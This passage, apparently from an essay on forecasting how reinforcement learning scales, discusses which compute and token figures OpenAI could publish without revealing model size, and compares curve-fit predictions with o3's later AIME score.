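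OpenAI would have to be careful about publishing both the FLOP and the tokens for an answer, because anyone with both could calculate the model's size. Tokens alone are therefore the better label for the test-time panel. On the training panel, the company could give both FLOP and average answer length without revealing the model's size, as long as it kept the number of rollouts secret.

Even with all the data, the ceiling would remain uncertain, so the forecast belongs on the list. The example curves with ceilings of 80% and 100% both fit the ends of the training panel, but they predict scores of 74% and 80% for ten times as much compute. OpenAI's later chart shows o3 scoring 88% at that point. This is above both predictions, but it is weak evidence against either curve because OpenAI had switched to a different version of AIME and trained o3 to use tools. If OpenAI had published a forecast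 in 2024 and kept the test the same, the o3 result would have been good evidence about how RL scales.
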